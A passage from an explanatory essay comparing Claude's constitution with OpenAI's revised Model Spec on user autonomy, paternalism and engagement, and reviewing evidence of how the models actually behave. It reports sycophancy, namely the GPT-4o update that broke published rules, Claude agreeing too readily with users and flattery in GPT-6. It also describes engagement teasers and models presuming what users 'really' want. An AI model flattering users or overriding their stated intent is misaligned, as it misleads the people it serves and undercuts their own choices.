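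These aims do not amount to an objective that anyone could calculate. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and concedes that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also leaves open whose judgement counts as good. A Lawfare article objects that Claude's constitution takes the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern, a Western view that many people do not share. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would give outsiders a public text to argue from, though they would still have to interpret it.

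OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to a capability aim, but OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation.

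The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Likewise, if a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake, it should check with them, and order the cake if they explicitly override the earlier instruction. thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example about job offers, in which the model may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

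OpenAI said in March 2026 that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does not benefit them. In October 2025 it had added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The company gave this section its highest level of authority, which neither developers nor users can override, so it is in effect a limit.

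### Evidence of how the models behave

Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of these policies. OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In its March post, OpenAI explained that training can lag behind the Spec, can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and can never cover every situation.

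*SpecEval* (2025) reports that significant gaps remain between models' behavior and their developers' specifications. It cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which broke rules OpenAI had already published. OpenAI has since released its own tests, which use a small number of scenarios to cover as much of the Spec as possible. OpenAI believes the results show real improvement in newer models, though it notes that a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by newer rules. Independent tests would be more convincing, because OpenAI chose these scenarios and interpreted the results itself.

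Product changes offer some indirect evidence. In March 2026, six months after adding its commitment about time on site, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". One would expect such teasers from a system designed to keep people talking, though their presence does not show that OpenAI had been trying to do that. On the day of the October revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change.

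The closest evidence about Claude comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that it sometimes agreed too readily with what users already believed. Anthropic's policy tells Claude to avoid this. But none of this evidence shows whether a policy on autonomy leaves people more able to act for themselves. A developer could test that by randomly assigning users to models trained with and without the policy, then measuring months later what people in each group can do on their own.
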